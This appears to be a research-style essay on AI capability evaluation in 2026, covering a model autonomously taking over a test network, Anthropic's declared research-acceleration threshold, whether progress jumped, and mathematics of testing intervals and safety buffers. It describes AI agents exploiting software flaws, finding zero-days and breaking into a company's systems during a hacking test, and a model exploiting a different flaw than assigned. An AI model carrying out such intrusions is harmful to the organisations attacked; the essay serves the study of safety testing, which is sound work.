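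Thesis9's *Can GPT-6.2 Astra Hack a Network on Its Own?* (2026) explains that the test conditions helped the models in several ways. OpenAI's cyber safeguards were off, and no security team was watching or responding. A setup mistake also gave the models more access to internal systems than the institute intended. They had no passwords, but they effectively started like an intruder who already has a foothold. The result is therefore stronger evidence that the models can take over a network from the inside than that they can get in from outside. The institute plans to test the two separately.

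The models also had no internet access, which made the task harder. The network was smaller than most companies' and had no cloud systems or real users, so the result is less general. A smaller network gives an attacker less to search but also fewer weak points. The institute regards the result as a lower limit on what the models can do and thinks it supports OpenAI's Critical rating, especially the part of the definition about carrying out a new attack when given only a goal.

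Eleven successes in eleven runs imply, with 95% confidence, a true success rate of at least 76% under these conditions. Twelve failures in twelve runs would be compatible with a rate of up to 22%. If Sol had about twelve attempts, the success rate rose by more than 50 points from one OpenAI model to the next, enough to pass both an alarm set at 30% and a threshold set at 60% at once.

### Did earlier scores show it coming?

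On easier tests, OpenAI's models had improved at every step. GPT-5.4 scored 52.4% on the institute's expert-level hacking tasks and GPT-5.5 scored 71.4%, according to Digital Watch's *GPT-5.5 ranks among strongest models in UK cyber evaluation*. GPT-5.5 also completed an older range, The Last Ones, in three of ten attempts. The range is a 32-step attack on a network of about 20 machines, which the institute estimates would take a human expert 20 hours. Sol then got the best result on this range in a comparison described in The Decoder's *Open weight models now match frontier cyber performance*.

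There were also more direct signs. Irregular's *Assessing GPT-5.6 Sol Against Offensive Security Benchmarks* reports that Sol had already found several zero-days in widely used software and mobile devices while attempting the FrontierCyber challenges. Before OpenAI said anything about Astra's rating, AI agents in one of its hacking tests had broken into the systems of Hugging Face, a company that hosts AI models, though Astra was not involved.

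So an observer in July had good reason to expect that the next model would beat a harder network, but no one could say how much harder. The institute cannot quantify the difference in difficulty between The Last Ones and Zero Energy, so a model's success on the older range is little help in predicting when one will succeed on the new range. The institute's chief executive, Henry de Zoete, said they had expected Zero Energy to remain unbeaten for much longer, and Geo News' *OpenAI models crack 'hardest' UK cybersecurity test* (2026) describes the institute as caught off guard.

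Part of the problem was that the tests in between left a better model almost no room to score higher. According to the AI Security Institute's *How fast is autonomous AI cyber capability advancing?*, by May 2026 GPT-5.5 solved five of the six longest tasks in the institute's set of narrower exercises every time. It also solved the sixth every time once the institute lifted a limit on how much text the model could process.

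Scoring partial progress might have helped. On The Last Ones, the AI Security Institute counts how many of the 32 steps a model completes. In July, the institute's *How Far Behind the Frontier are Leading Open Weight Models on Cyber?* reported that the Chinese model GLM-5.2 kept pace with Claude Opus 4.6 as far as step 11 and then stalled. A network without a planned route has no fixed list of steps to count, but evaluators could still record whether a model had obtained a password or taken over its first machine.

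Sol may also have been closer to succeeding than its score of zero suggests. The institute notes that it might have succeeded with more time, more computing or different instructions. Both Astra models are more economical than Sol. GPT-6 Astra matched or beat Sol on many hacking tests with far less text, and Irregular put its cost per success at about a third of Sol's. When a test has a fixed budget, a slight gain in efficiency can take a model from always failing to always succeeding. Some of the jump on Zero Energy could therefore reflect a gradual gain in efficiency. Once both Astra models succeeded every time, only time and cost could show that GPT-6.2 was better, and its median time was 64% lower.

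OpenAI's assessment had a similar gap. OpenAI retired the two main tests it had used for the High level in hacking because recent models had saturated them. Astra scored 100% on ExploitBench, which asks for working attacks on known flaws, even at its lowest effort setting, but it may have seen some of those flaws in training. In one task it failed to exploit the flaw it was given and exploited a different one from memory. OpenAI built a replacement from more recent flaws and added two new tests, one of them its own. It also ran Sol on these tests for comparison, but results from one earlier model don't establish a trend against which to measure a jump.

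### A threshold met by expectation

Anthropic made a very different kind of declaration in November 2026, concerning a doubling of the pace of AI progress, which a test of a single model cannot establish. For the threshold to be met, Anthropic must observe or expect such a doubling, and automated research, rather than more staff or computing power, must plausibly explain a substantial part of it. The trend must also seem likely to bring even greater acceleration if it continues.

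Anthropic described this threshold in the prospectus for its planned public share sale. *Derived from Lagging Indicators* (Zinner, 2026) follows the wording through three versions. On 26 October, Anthropic warned investors that it might not notice a significant acceleration until afterwards. On 2 November, it added that this had already happened and that it "may imminently meet" the threshold. On 10 November, it said it had determined that the threshold was met, based on its overall rate of progress and what it expected from future models, not on what it had observed from current models.

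A day earlier, Anthropic had published its assessment of Claude Mythos 5.2, its newest released model. It did not think the model had met the threshold, but it was uncertain. The two statements are compatible, since one is about a single model and the other is about where the company's research is heading. Under Anthropic's policy, the threshold would also be met by a model that could replace all its research staff at a competitive cost, and Anthropic said Mythos 5.2 did not seem close to that.

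The evidence already put Anthropic very close to the threshold. Its August risk report put the acceleration at less than twofold. METR, which saw the unredacted version, calculated that Anthropic's own figures implied a factor of 1.97. At that rate, one year brings as much progress as 23.6 months at the normal pace, about eleven days short of two years' worth. No one can measure AI progress precisely enough to distinguish that from a doubling. METR thought it plausible that Anthropic had crossed the threshold by 15 July, although most of the relevant researchers at both organisations leaned towards thinking it had not.

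The cause of the acceleration is also uncertain, which matters because the threshold requires a substantial contribution from automation. Anthropic was fairly confident that the speed-up in 2025 came mainly from things other than AI, but thought its models had been a key factor in the faster trends since. On 5 November, AP (2026) reported an independent group's finding that Anthropic was developing AI about twice as fast as a year earlier. This finding does not settle whether the threshold has been crossed, because the policy compares progress with what would happen without much help from AI, not with the previous year's pace.

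A good argument for declaring a threshold on the basis of forecasts is that faster progress shows up in test scores only after the research behind it is finished, so a company that waits for the scores will tighten its safeguards too late. Anthropic's admission that it missed an earlier acceleration strengthens this argument. But outsiders cannot check Anthropic's decision. The company has not said which future models it has in mind or how much acceleration it expects from them, and METR says redactions kept it from passing on some of the company's forecasts. Zinner also found no announcement of the determination outside the prospectus. If the expected acceleration does not appear, it will be hard to tell whether Anthropic raised a false alarm or acted early.

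### How often a warning came first

Some public notice preceded the final decision in all five declarations, but the lead time varied widely. It was about three months for Claude Opus 4. For ChatGPT agent, it was nearly five months from the first warning and one month from the second, and for GPT-5.3-Codex it was about two months. OpenAI gave notice of Astra's rating 25 days before confirming it, and Anthropic's investors had eight days' notice. Five cases are too few to show that warnings are getting shorter, especially since the warnings were of different kinds. In the first three cases, the company was warning about future models, while the Astra notice was based on tests of the same model that was later confirmed as Critical.

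Astra is the closest case in this record to a model crossing a threshold unnoticed. OpenAI rated Sol High when it assessed that model, and within about five weeks of Sol's release, it could not rule out that the next model, Astra, was Critical. Testing identified this before Astra was available to the public, but too late for its use inside the company. OpenAI's framework requires safeguards at the Critical level even for internal use, and OpenAI had to pause work on Astra that did not yet meet them. Some staff had therefore been running a model that may already have been Critical without the required safeguards. How long this lasted depends on when in training Astra passed the threshold, which a test at the end can't show.

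No developer in the table skipped a level. In biology, OpenAI's models went from Low to Medium with o1-preview and to High ten months later. In hacking, they went from Medium with deep research to High twelve months later, and to Critical seven months after that. This is mildly reassuring, but the levels are so broad that a model would need an enormous gain to skip one. A model can also go from the bottom of a level to the top without its rating changing. Sol and GPT-5.3-Codex were both rated High, despite five months of development between them.

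The record is weaker evidence about the size of jumps than the number of declarations suggests. Only Astra's rating rests mainly on tests of the dangerous ability itself. OpenAI's models could have actually crossed the biology threshold at any time since about July 2025, or not at all, so the date is uncertain by more than a year. The evidence is consistent with a gain that took a week or one that took ten months.

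The cases are also a biased sample, since they include only crossings that a developer noticed and made public. If a model crossed a threshold and its tests didn't detect this, the crossing would appear in the record only if someone later retested the model with better methods. Anthropic is the only company in these cases that acknowledged being late, in its admission about its own research speed, and it didn't give a date for the acceleration it had missed.

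## Did progress jump in 2026 or move to a faster trend?

GPT-6 Astra was the second model of 2026 to be far better at hacking than its predecessors. Anthropic announced the first, Claude Mythos Preview, in April, and withheld it from general release because of its hacking ability. How often a developer needs to test depends on whether such a gain is a jump or a trend break. After a jump, growth returns to its old pace, and an interval between tests that used to be short enough is short enough again. After a trend break, growth stays faster, and the developer has to shorten every later interval in proportion.

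### Anthropic's two-line fit

Anthropic measured the gain on the AECI, an index it calculated from about 300 models, mostly from Epoch AI's public data, and hundreds of benchmarks, mostly Anthropic's own. It fitted the trend only to Claude models that set a new record, each in its best configuration, which left few data points. It then chose one of these models as a breakpoint, fitted one straight line to the scores before it and another to the scores after it, and divided the later slope by the earlier one. A ratio of 2 would mean that the index had begun to rise twice as fast.

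Anthropic did this three times, using each of the three models before Mythos Preview as the breakpoint. The ratio came out between 1.86 and 4.3. Some simple algebra shows that one unusually good model could produce a range this wide. Suppose every earlier model lies exactly on a trend of s points a month, and the newest is L months ahead of it. If the breakpoint model came out T months before the newest, the score has risen by s × (T + L) points in T months. Dividing that slope by the old one gives

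slope ratio = (T + L) / T = 1 + L / T

This assumes that the second line runs straight from the breakpoint to the newest model. The table uses a made-up lead of seven months.

| Time from breakpoint to newest model | Slope ratio |
|---|---|
| 8 months | 1.9 |
| 4 months | 2.8 |
| 2 months | 4.5 |

In this example, only one release departed from the old trend, yet the slope ratios cover nearly the same range as Anthropic's. A slope ratio calculated just after a big release therefore can't show whether progress jumped once or moved to a faster trend. Anthropic acknowledged that it did not know whether later models would stay on the steeper line.

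Anthropic also checked how stable the ratio was by removing families of benchmarks and groups of models. It recalculated the index as of each earlier release, too, to see whether every new model had looked like a trend break when it was new. It was most uncertain about the choice of benchmarks. Most are too easy for Mythos Preview, so the model's score depends on the few that are hard enough, and a different reasonable selection could have raised or lowered it. The error bars come from 100 recalculations, each using a random 80% of the benchmarks. They reflect the effect of dropping some of Anthropic's benchmarks, but not the effect of adding other kinds.

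Single tasks give a less tidy picture than the index. The table shows five of the tests that Anthropic uses for AI research skills.

| Research task | Opus 4.5 | Opus 4.6 | Mythos Preview |
|---|---|---|---|
| Making low-level chip code faster | 252× | 190× | 399× |
| Making language-model training faster | 17× | 34× | 52× |
| Forecasting a time series (error, lower is better) | 5.71 | 5.80 | 4.55 |
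| Training a simulated four-legged robot (score) | 19.5 | 21.0 | 30.9 |
| Writing a compiler (share of hard tests passed) | 69% | 66% | 77% |

On four of the five tasks, Opus 4.6 did about as well as Opus 4.5 or worse, and Mythos Preview then did much better. On the fifth, language-model training, each new model added about the same amount. In the first row, Opus 4.6 made the chip code 427 times faster when it had an experimental set of tools, which beats Mythos Preview's result with the standard tools. A developer that had tested only the standard setup would have credited the new model with a gain that Opus 4.6 could already reach with better tools.

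### The models that followed

If the growth rate had permanently doubled, the next model should also have been well above the old trend. Claude Opus 4.7, which came out after Mythos Preview, scored only about one AECI point above that trend. A gap that small could be noise, and on its own it suggests that Mythos Preview was a jump rather than the start of a faster trend.

Scores for later models changed the evidence. METR, which had access to confidential Anthropic data, published a graph of AECI scores that included several unreleased models, and the forum writer dprkay (2026) redrew it with different trend lines in *dprkay's Shortform*. dprkay accepts METR's argument that a jump alone does not explain the scores, but finds that a jump at Mythos Preview followed by a slope 1.63 times the earlier one fits them quite well. The factor is 1.69 if the steeper line starts ten weeks later, to allow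 time for Anthropic's researchers to benefit from using the model.

The result also depends on which models the trend line includes. Without the Mythos models, the index rises by almost 35 points a year, faster than the 27 to 29 points of the Mythos line. Those two lines would soon cross, and dprkay suspects that the Opus models were partly catching up because Anthropic could now train them on the stronger model's outputs. If so, Opus 4.7 was not evidence that progress had returned to its old pace, because it came too early to benefit from that training.

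dprkay's best guess is that Anthropic was progressing about 1.5 times as fast as before for much of 2026, and reached twice the old pace only recently. But the error bars are large enough that a single straight line, or a smooth curve, might describe the true scores just as well. The starting point is uncertain too. As nostalgebraist pointed out, Anthropic's scores on the public index had already begun to rise faster in late 2025, before Mythos Preview existed.

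Most of this evidence fits a jump combined with a moderately faster trend. Anthropic could not have known that in April, when it had to decide how soon to test again, because it had only one model above the line, which either a jump or a faster trend would have produced.

### Was it a leap in hacking?

Mythos Preview was the first model to finish The Last Ones, the AI Security Institute's simulated 32-step attack. Claude Opus 4.6 had already come close, and GPT-5.5 finished it soon afterwards. The ability seems to have appeared suddenly if we count only completed attacks, but models had already been completing more of the steps for some time.

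To settle the disagreement, Epoch AI's *Are Mythos’ cyber capabilities overhyped?* (2026) combined about fifteen hacking benchmarks into one score, using a method similar to the ECI's. These scores had risen in a roughly straight line since early 2025. Mythos Preview was about seven months ahead of that line (90% confidence interval 3 to 13 months), and GPT-5.5 was about three months ahead (1 to 5 months).

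Epoch AI gives two reasons why some people had found Mythos Preview and GPT-5.5 about equally good. First, Anthropic had let outsiders test an early version of Mythos Preview, which was very close to GPT-5.5, as well as the stronger version it gave its partners in April. Second, many of the tests people first used for the comparison were almost too easy to show a difference.

The highest achievable score on a test can be well below 100%. In ExploitGym, models have to turn each of 898 real software flaws into a way of running their own code on the target. The designers estimate that only 60% to 70% of the flaws allow this, so Epoch AI treats 65% as the maximum score. A developer that didn't know about this ceiling might think a model scoring 60% could still improve a lot.

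The newer tests separated the models better. On the AI Security Institute's other range, Cooling Tower, the April version of Mythos Preview succeeded in three of ten attempts, and every other model failed all ten. That is suggestive, but the numbers are small. If Mythos Preview and one other model were equally able and had three successes between them in 20 attempts, Mythos Preview would get all three by luck about 11% of the time. The evidence for a jump is convincing more because several tests agree than because of any one result.

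The jump was in developing exploits, which means turning a known flaw into a working attack. Epoch AI is much less sure that there was a jump in finding flaws. Across 21 notable organisations, the number of serious vulnerabilities found was 142% above the 2025 baseline in April and 262% above it in May. But Anthropic had offered its partners up to $100 million in free use of its models to look for flaws, and older models might have found many of the same flaws with the same budget. According to the security startup AISLE, even some small open models could recognise several of the flaws that Anthropic had used to demonstrate Mythos Preview.

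Mythos Preview can be compared with earlier AI tools on the software library curl, because curl's maintainers had already searched the code with several of them. Mythos Preview reported five problems, of which one was a real but minor flaw and four were false alarms. The lead maintainer saw no evidence that it found problems better than the earlier tools had.

An attacker needs to find a flaw and then exploit it. If models were already good at finding flaws, exploitation was the weak step, and improving that step alone could greatly raise the success rate of a whole attack. The leap could therefore still be dangerous despite the evidence from curl. That evidence does mean that a test of flaw-finding would have shown a gradual rise and missed exploitation, the part of the ability that changed most.

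Hacking ability then seems to have grown more slowly within this family of models. On a set of complete attacks from the security company Irregular, Mythos Preview succeeded 29.2% of the time, and Mythos 5, released two months later, succeeded 36.7% of the time. Claude Opus 4.8 was newer than Mythos Preview but succeeded 16.6% of the time.

### Model size, algorithms or the choice of tests

The choice of tests probably changed the size of Mythos Preview's lead, but it is unlikely to explain all of the lead in hacking. Anthropic's index relies on internal benchmarks that outsiders can't inspect, so it is reasonable to suspect that its choice of tests produced the leap. But Epoch AI used a different collection of tests, mostly from other organisations, and even the low end of its confidence interval puts Mythos Preview three months ahead.

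Model size is a better candidate. Mythos is a larger class of model than Opus. Mythos Preview cost users about five times as much as Opus, which is weak evidence that it was about five times as large. If so, Anthropic made one large increase in size, which it cannot repeat with every release. The difference in size would also explain why Opus 4.7 and Opus 4.8 trailed Mythos Preview, an older model.

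After interviewing the people involved, Anthropic instead concluded that the gains it could identify came from human research, without significant help from the AI models of the time. It called this its most direct evidence, but also the evidence it could share least, because the details would help competitors. Its staff estimated that Mythos Preview itself made them about four times as productive, but Anthropic calculated that this would less than double the pace of progress, because researchers also need computing power to test their ideas.

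Better algorithms alone don't explain well why Opus 4.7 ended up so near the old trend. Anthropic could presumably have used the same discoveries in that model, and dprkay argues that it must then have used unusually little compute on it. METR was confident that Anthropic's acceleration did not come from a faster increase in training compute. But Anthropic could still have had a large model in April if its compute was growing steadily and Mythos Preview was the model that received a full share of it.

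The most plausible account is that new methods were applied first to an unusually large model. This combination matters because a testing rule can catch the increase in size but miss the better methods. A model five times as large, trained on the same amount of text, takes about five times the compute, so Anthropic's old fourfold rule would have required a test before the end of the run. Gains from a better method would have triggered that rule only if someone had already worked out how much extra compute would produce the same gains.

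### OpenAI's loss curve bends in February

Pretraining loss offers a different kind of evidence about the pace of progress. On 22 November, OpenAI's chief scientist published *Perplexity and Intelligence* (Pachocki, 2026) and released the pretraining loss of OpenAI's models since GPT-3.5. He argued that AI models' other abilities come from training them to predict text better, and that developers should use loss as a common measure of progress. He also proposed something similar to a testing interval, in which each developer would set limits on loss and not cross the next one until its ability to understand and monitor its models had reached some milestone.

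Cotra, Denain and Cunningham fitted two straight lines to the 13 models. Loss fell by about 0.022 a year until February 2026 and by about 0.156 a year afterwards, which is 7.1 times as fast. They left out an unreleased model that OpenAI had also plotted. Other fits to the same data give factors from four to ten, according to Techkoll's *METR föreslår förklaring till glappet mellan Open AI:s perplexitet och kapacitetsmåtten* (2026).

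These numbers are easier to understand as probabilities. A model's loss is the average negative logarithm of the probability it gave to each correct next token (Raschka, 2026, *Pre-training is (still) not plateauing*). A loss of 0.90, about the level of GPT-4o, corresponds to a typical probability of 41%. At the old rate, that probability grows by about 2% in a year, to 42%. At the new rate, it grows by 17%, to 48%.

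METR also notes that standard scaling laws would have predicted a slowdown. Under a power law, each further drop in loss of the same size takes a larger multiple of compute than the last. Steady scaling therefore can't explain the apparent speedup in 2026. The possible explanations are a burst of extra compute, a burst of better methods, or a flaw in the measurement.

### A backlog, a breakthrough or an artefact?

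The bend in the trend may come from two years of delayed work arriving at once. gw (2026), in *gw's Shortform*, points out that OpenAI was widely known to have failed to scale up its pretraining for about two years. That ended with a model code-named Spud, which OpenAI's president, Greg Brockman, described as two years of research bearing fruit together. Spud dates from about March 2026, when the bend occurs. gw estimates that five or six months passed between Spud and the pretraining behind GPT-6.2 Astra, enough time for a largest-scale run of three to four months. gw suggests that OpenAI spent those months applying its stored-up research and using computing power that it couldn't exploit before. gw doesn't claim to have proved this, but thinks that any more dramatic explanation should have to be shown to be better, and faults METR's analysis for leaving this one out.

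A rough calculation suggests that a backlog could explain much of the acceleration. At the two fitted rates, loss fell by about 0.04 in the two years before February 2026 and by about 0.12 in the nine months after it, which averages about 0.06 a year over the whole period. If OpenAI's research had advanced at this steady pace while its models barely improved, the acceleration compared with the years before would be a little under threefold, not sevenfold.

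Mowshowitz notes that GPT-5.5, from April 2026, has about the same loss as GPT-4.5, an unusually large model that OpenAI had released more than a year earlier. This supports gw's account, because it means the first part of the steep stretch brought OpenAI back to a level it had already reached, though presumably at a much lower cost. In an update to its analysis, METR notes that Anthropic's loss also seems to have fallen faster in 2026, but less clearly than OpenAI's, partly because it had kept falling in the years when OpenAI's was nearly flat. This also fits gw's account, since Anthropic would have had less to catch up on.

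If the backlog explains the bend, loss should fall more slowly once OpenAI has used up the backlog. There is no sign of a slowdown yet, since the unreleased model's loss is well below GPT-6.2 Astra's. But one more model isn't enough to settle the question, for the same reason that Mythos Preview wasn't.

If Ord is right to suspect a measurement artefact, it would also explain the bend. Developers have shifted their training towards code, so newer models might be better at predicting OpenAI's sample of its own code without being better at predicting text in general. Ivanov's *At fixed perplexity, open weight models improve* tested a similar possibility on open models, whose files anyone can download. Ivanov calculated the loss of the models underlying 19 reasoning models on code, web pages and miscellaneous text, all written after the models' training data ended. The three losses moved closely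 together, and his main result hardly depended on which one he used.

This makes it less likely, though still possible, that code alone produced the bend. Ivanov's models came from companies that publish their models, and none of them was trained to work on OpenAI's codebase. His test would also not detect an error in OpenAI's own calculation. Mowshowitz doubts that the bend is an artefact. Anthropic's curve, which is based on different text, is the best reason to agree with him, although METR cautions that the two series can't be compared directly.

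### Why the capability scores show no matching bend

If pretraining improved so much faster, test scores should have risen faster too. METR found no corresponding break in the ECI or in a similar index of its own, according to a research note of 5 December reported by Techkoll. The note's tentative explanation is that models also differ in how well they use the text they write while working on a problem. A model can improve at this without getting better at predicting text, as happened when OpenAI introduced reasoning models. Both indexes let models write at length, so this skill can affect their scores. OpenAI's progress may have come first from one source and then from the other, making its overall progress steadier than the progress from either source.

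The open models Ivanov studied give an idea of how large the second source is. At a fixed pretraining loss, their ECI scores rose by 6.9 points a year (95% interval 4.8 to 9.0). The best open models gained 13.3 points a year overall, so about half of their progress would have continued even if loss had stopped falling. Ivanov is not sure that this result applies to the leading companies' models. If it does, a developer that scheduled its tests by pretraining loss would miss about half of its models' gains.

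Kaplan still considers loss an excellent research tool because researchers can use it to forecast how strong a model will be after pretraining. But dangerous capability evaluations assess the finished model.

### A steady pace for time horizons

METR's time horizons show no new acceleration either. Kinniment and colleagues reported in November 2026 that horizons on METR's tasks, mostly in software, were doubling about every 3.6 months, compared with METR's original estimate of seven months. But METR had already put the doubling time for recent models at about 3.5 months by early 2026, according to *METR Time Horizons*. Progress sped up around 2024, as it did on the ECI, and the pace then stayed roughly constant through the releases of Mythos Preview and Astra.

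A doubling every 3.6 months is about a tenfold increase in a year. The best models had a horizon of about an hour in March 2025, so at this pace they would have reached about 47 hours by November 2026. The highest figure Kinniment and colleagues give is 27 hours. They measured it on a new and harder set of tasks, and a single horizon estimate can be off by about a factor of two, so the figure is consistent with the trend but is not evidence that models jumped ahead of it.

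Critics have questioned whether such long horizons mean the same thing as short ones. Nguyen and Fithian's results are fairly reassuring about recent progress, because the flat stretch they found ends at about half an hour, and doublings above that have been about equally hard. ErnestScribbler points out that METR may have given its longest tasks to stronger professionals, who finish sooner, though only METR could check this. If it did, it recorded those tasks as shorter than they are for most people, and horizons have grown faster than it estimated.

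Naam (2026) argues in *The Most Important Charts in AI are Wrong* that the trend exaggerates what models can do outside of tests. OpenAI and Google have published data on how long a task their models can complete at work. At an 80% success rate, horizons extrapolated from benchmark scores were 33 times as long as the one OpenAI observed and 41 times as long as Google's. Between June and October, OpenAI's observed horizon also grew much more slowly than the extrapolated ones. Real work is messier than a test, with unclear goals and results that nobody can check automatically.

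Some dangerous abilities may lag behind test results in the same way. Breaking into a practice network is similar to a benchmark task, while running a long criminal operation against a real company is more like ordinary work. This lag gives developers a safety margin, but they don't know how large it is, and a single improvement in handling messy tasks could remove it.

### What this does to the clock

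Raw training compute has become a poor way to time assessments. Kaplan revealed in December that most of the Claude models Anthropic released in 2026, including some that advanced the frontier, took fewer than 10²⁶ operations to train. The largest GPT-3 model of 2020 took about 1/320 of that number. Kaplan added that public estimates had typically been too high, and that better algorithms have driven most of the growth in capabilities in recent years. If a company keeps improving its models with roughly the same amount of training compute, an assessment interval defined as a fourfold increase in raw compute never ends.

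Effective compute is supposed to solve this, but the result depends on how the developer estimates it. In *Pretraining progress is mostly coming from data*, Patel and Han (2026) estimated algorithmic progress by training small models with the public methods and text collections of each year from 2019 to 2025, then comparing their scores on fairly easy tests. Better data made training 12 times as efficient over the period, and better model designs made it 3.7 times as efficient. Together that is about 44-fold in six years, or 1.9-fold a year, far below the sixfold a year that Ho and colleagues estimated from the benchmark scores of actual models. Patel and Han covered only pretraining, at a tiny scale, so their figure is probably too low for a leading company.

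OpenAI's loss data offer another way to estimate effective compute. Under the power law that Kaplan and colleagues found in 2020, a fourfold increase in compute lowers loss by 6.7%, or by 0.06 from a starting loss of 0.90. The table shows how soon the next test would be due under each estimate if a rule required one after every fourfold increase in effective compute.

| How the developer counts compute | Time until the next test |
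|---|---|
| Raw compute, with the same budget for every model | Never |
| Better algorithms at 1.9-fold a year (Patel and Han) | 26 months |
| Better algorithms at sixfold a year (Ho and colleagues) | 9 months |
| OpenAI's loss, at the pace before February 2026 | 33 months |
| OpenAI's loss, at the pace since February 2026 | 4.6 months |

The last two rows are very rough because the power law comes from older models and different text, but the contrast between them is still informative. In 2024 and 2025, when reasoning models brought some of the largest gains on record, a testing schedule based on loss would have left almost three years between tests. In 2026, it would have required a test every few months, even though the capability indexes kept rising at about the same pace as before.

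Patel and Han's finding about data adds a further difficulty, because a developer can add text that is especially useful for one skill, such as computer security. A twofold gain in average efficiency could therefore hide a much larger gain in a dangerous ability.

Testing at a fixed interval in months avoids these estimation problems, but the interval has to be short enough for the current pace. At the November doubling time, a model's horizon grows 3.2-fold in six months. At the older pace of seven months per doubling, the same growth would have taken almost a year. A developer that kept a six-month schedule from the early 2020s would now allow twice as many doublings between tests as it did then.

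Mythos Preview is an example of how a jump can add to the progress between tests. Suppose a developer tests every three months, its last model was exactly on Epoch AI's trend for hacking, and its next is seven months ahead of the trend. That is ten months of ordinary progress between two tests. A sixfold buffer covers about nine months if effective compute grows tenfold a year, so the new model could exceed the buffer before the developer tests it. At the ends of Epoch AI's confidence interval, the gain would be 6 months, well within the buffer, or 16 months, far beyond it.

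## What do uneven gains do to a fixed testing interval?

Suppose two developers' models gain the same number of points a year, one steadily and the other in jumps. A fixed testing interval may fully protect the first developer from crossing a threshold unnoticed but give the second almost no protection.

### If growth is steady

Let g be the number of points that a developer's best model gains each year on some capability scale, B the buffer in points, and T the interval between assessments in years. The next test is sure to come in time only if the gain in between, g × T, is no larger than the buffer:

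T ≤ B / g

Reasoning models have gained about 14 points a year on the ECI. With a hypothetical buffer of 5 points, the longest safe interval is 5/14 of a year, or about 4.3 months. If running the tests and putting safeguards in place takes another month, and development continues meanwhile, the interval has to shrink to about 3.3 months.

A longer interval makes an unseen crossing possible but not certain. Successive tests divide the scale into gaps, each as long as the gain between two tests. A crossing goes unseen only if the alarm level and the threshold, which are B points apart, fall in the same gap. A gap of X points has room for both over X − B points of its length, and no room if X is smaller than B. If the alarm level is equally likely to fall anywhere, this gives

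chance of an unseen crossing = average of max(X − B, 0) / average of X

With tests every six months, each gap is 7 points long, so the chance is 2/7, or 29%.

### If some of the growth comes in jumps

Now suppose that growth combines a steady drift of d points a year with jumps that come at random times, r of them a year on average. Jump sizes follow an exponential distribution with mean m, so small jumps are much more common than large ones. Total growth averages d + rm points a year. Jumps are assumed to be instantaneous, so an AI model can cross the whole buffer in one jump even if its developer tests continuously.

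How likely this is depends partly on whether the model passes the alarm level by drift or by a jump. Over many years, jumps cover rm points of the scale for every d points covered by drift, so the chance that a jump carries the model past the alarm is rm / (d + rm).

The same jump then has to go at least B points further to reach the threshold. Exponential distributions have no memory, which means that however far a jump has already gone, the distance still to come again averages m. The chance that this distance exceeds B is e^(−B/m). Multiplying the two chances gives

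chance of leaping the whole buffer = rm / (d + rm) × e^(−B/m)

In *First Passage through a Continuous Barrier*, Guillaume (2026) studies a process that combines drift, random fluctuations and exponentially distributed jumps, and proves that the distance by which a jump overshoots the barrier does not depend on where the process was just before. Guillaume also shows that, under certain conditions, the timing of such a jump cannot be predicted from the earlier path, whereas a process that drifts up to the barrier gives a series of signals first.

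The table applies the formula to two developers with the same average growth of 14 points a year, half of it in jumps, and the same buffer of 5 points.

| | One large jump a year | Seven small jumps a year |
|---|---|---|
| Drift (d) | 7 points a year | 7 points a year |
| Average size of a jump (m) | 7 points | 1 point |
| Chance that a jump passes the alarm | 50% | 50% |
| Chance that it goes at least 5 points further | 49% | 0.7% |
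| Chance of leaping the whole buffer | 24% | 0.3% |

The parameters are illustrative, since nobody has measured d, r or m for a dangerous capability. But gains of several points at once do happen. DeepSeek's R1 scored 6.6 ECI points above the model it was built on. *Over eight months of progress in two*, a discussion of Claude Mythos Preview, cites Anthropic's figure of 13.6 AECI points a year for its earlier trend. At that pace, eight months of progress would be about 9 points, nearly twice the buffer in the example.

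A developer could easily overestimate how long it can safely wait between tests. If jumps average one a year, 37% of years have none. After such a year, the developer would measure growth of only 7 points and might conclude that it could safely wait 8.6 months between tests. That is twice as long as would be safe even if growth were steady at its average rate.

The result also depends heavily on rare, large jumps, because Guillaume's proof holds only when jump sizes are exponentially distributed. Suppose the developer with seven jumps a year has mostly tiny ones, averaging half a point, but one in twenty comes from a group averaging 10.5 points. The average jump is still 1 point and total growth is still 14 points a year, but the chance of jumping past the buffer rises from 0.3% to about 16%. The large jumps come only about once every three years, so a three-year record has a 35% chance of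 containing none.

### What more frequent tests achieve

The formula for gaps between tests also works when the gains include jumps. The next table gives the chance of an unseen crossing for different testing intervals, assuming perfect tests and the same 5-point buffer.

| Time between tests | Steady growth | Seven small jumps a year | One large jump a year |
|---|---|---|---|
| 6 months | 29% | 31% | 42% |
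| 4.3 months | 0% | 17% | 37% |
| 3 months | 0% | 9% | 33% |
| 1 month | 0% | 2% | 27% |
| Continuous testing | 0% | 0.3% | 24% |

Testing every 4.3 months gives complete protection under steady growth, but leaves a 17% risk with small jumps and a 37% risk with large ones. Small jumps are dangerous mainly when several add up with the drift between two tests, so more frequent testing removes almost all of their risk. With large jumps, a 24% risk remains however often the developer tests, because a single jump can exceed the buffer.

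More frequent tests shorten the time a model spends past the threshold before anyone knows. A jump is equally likely to come at any point between two tests, so if it crosses the threshold, the next test is half an interval away on average. That is three months with half-yearly tests and about two weeks with monthly ones. If people are using the model without the necessary safeguards, this reduction is a large benefit. But testing more often doesn't make the jump smaller, and some harms, such as the theft of the model's files, may take only a day.

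How often a developer tests also matters less if capability changes only when a new model is ready. If it tests its best finished model every week, it will get roughly the same score until the next model arrives, and then a much higher one. To see that gain in smaller steps, it would have to test the new model during training.

### Wider buffers and smaller steps

Since B and m enter the exponential only as a ratio, doubling the buffer has the same effect as halving the average jump. Either change would halve the risk from large jumps, from 24% to 12%.

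Rearranging the formula gives the buffer that a developer needs if it will accept a chance p of a leap over the whole buffer:

B = m × ln(rm / ((d + rm) × p))

For p = 1%, the developer with small jumps needs a buffer of about 4 points, and the one with large jumps needs about 27. At 14 points a year, a 27-point buffer means the alarm would typically go off nearly two years before the model became dangerous, and the developer might have no test that could detect such an early sign.

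To use the formula, a company would have to decide what p it accepts. In *Evaluating AI Providers' Frontier Safety Frameworks*, Stelling, Murray and colleagues (2025) compared the published safety policies of twelve companies with practice in industries such as aviation and nuclear power. Every company scored below 25% on defining how much risk it would tolerate. The policies often use words such as "severe" and "acceptable" without measurable conditions. Because dangerous capabilities could arise unexpectedly, Stelling and colleagues recommend that companies add safety margins to their thresholds and specify safeguards in advance. If the safeguards already exist when a model reaches the alarm threshold, the company needs less of the buffer to respond.

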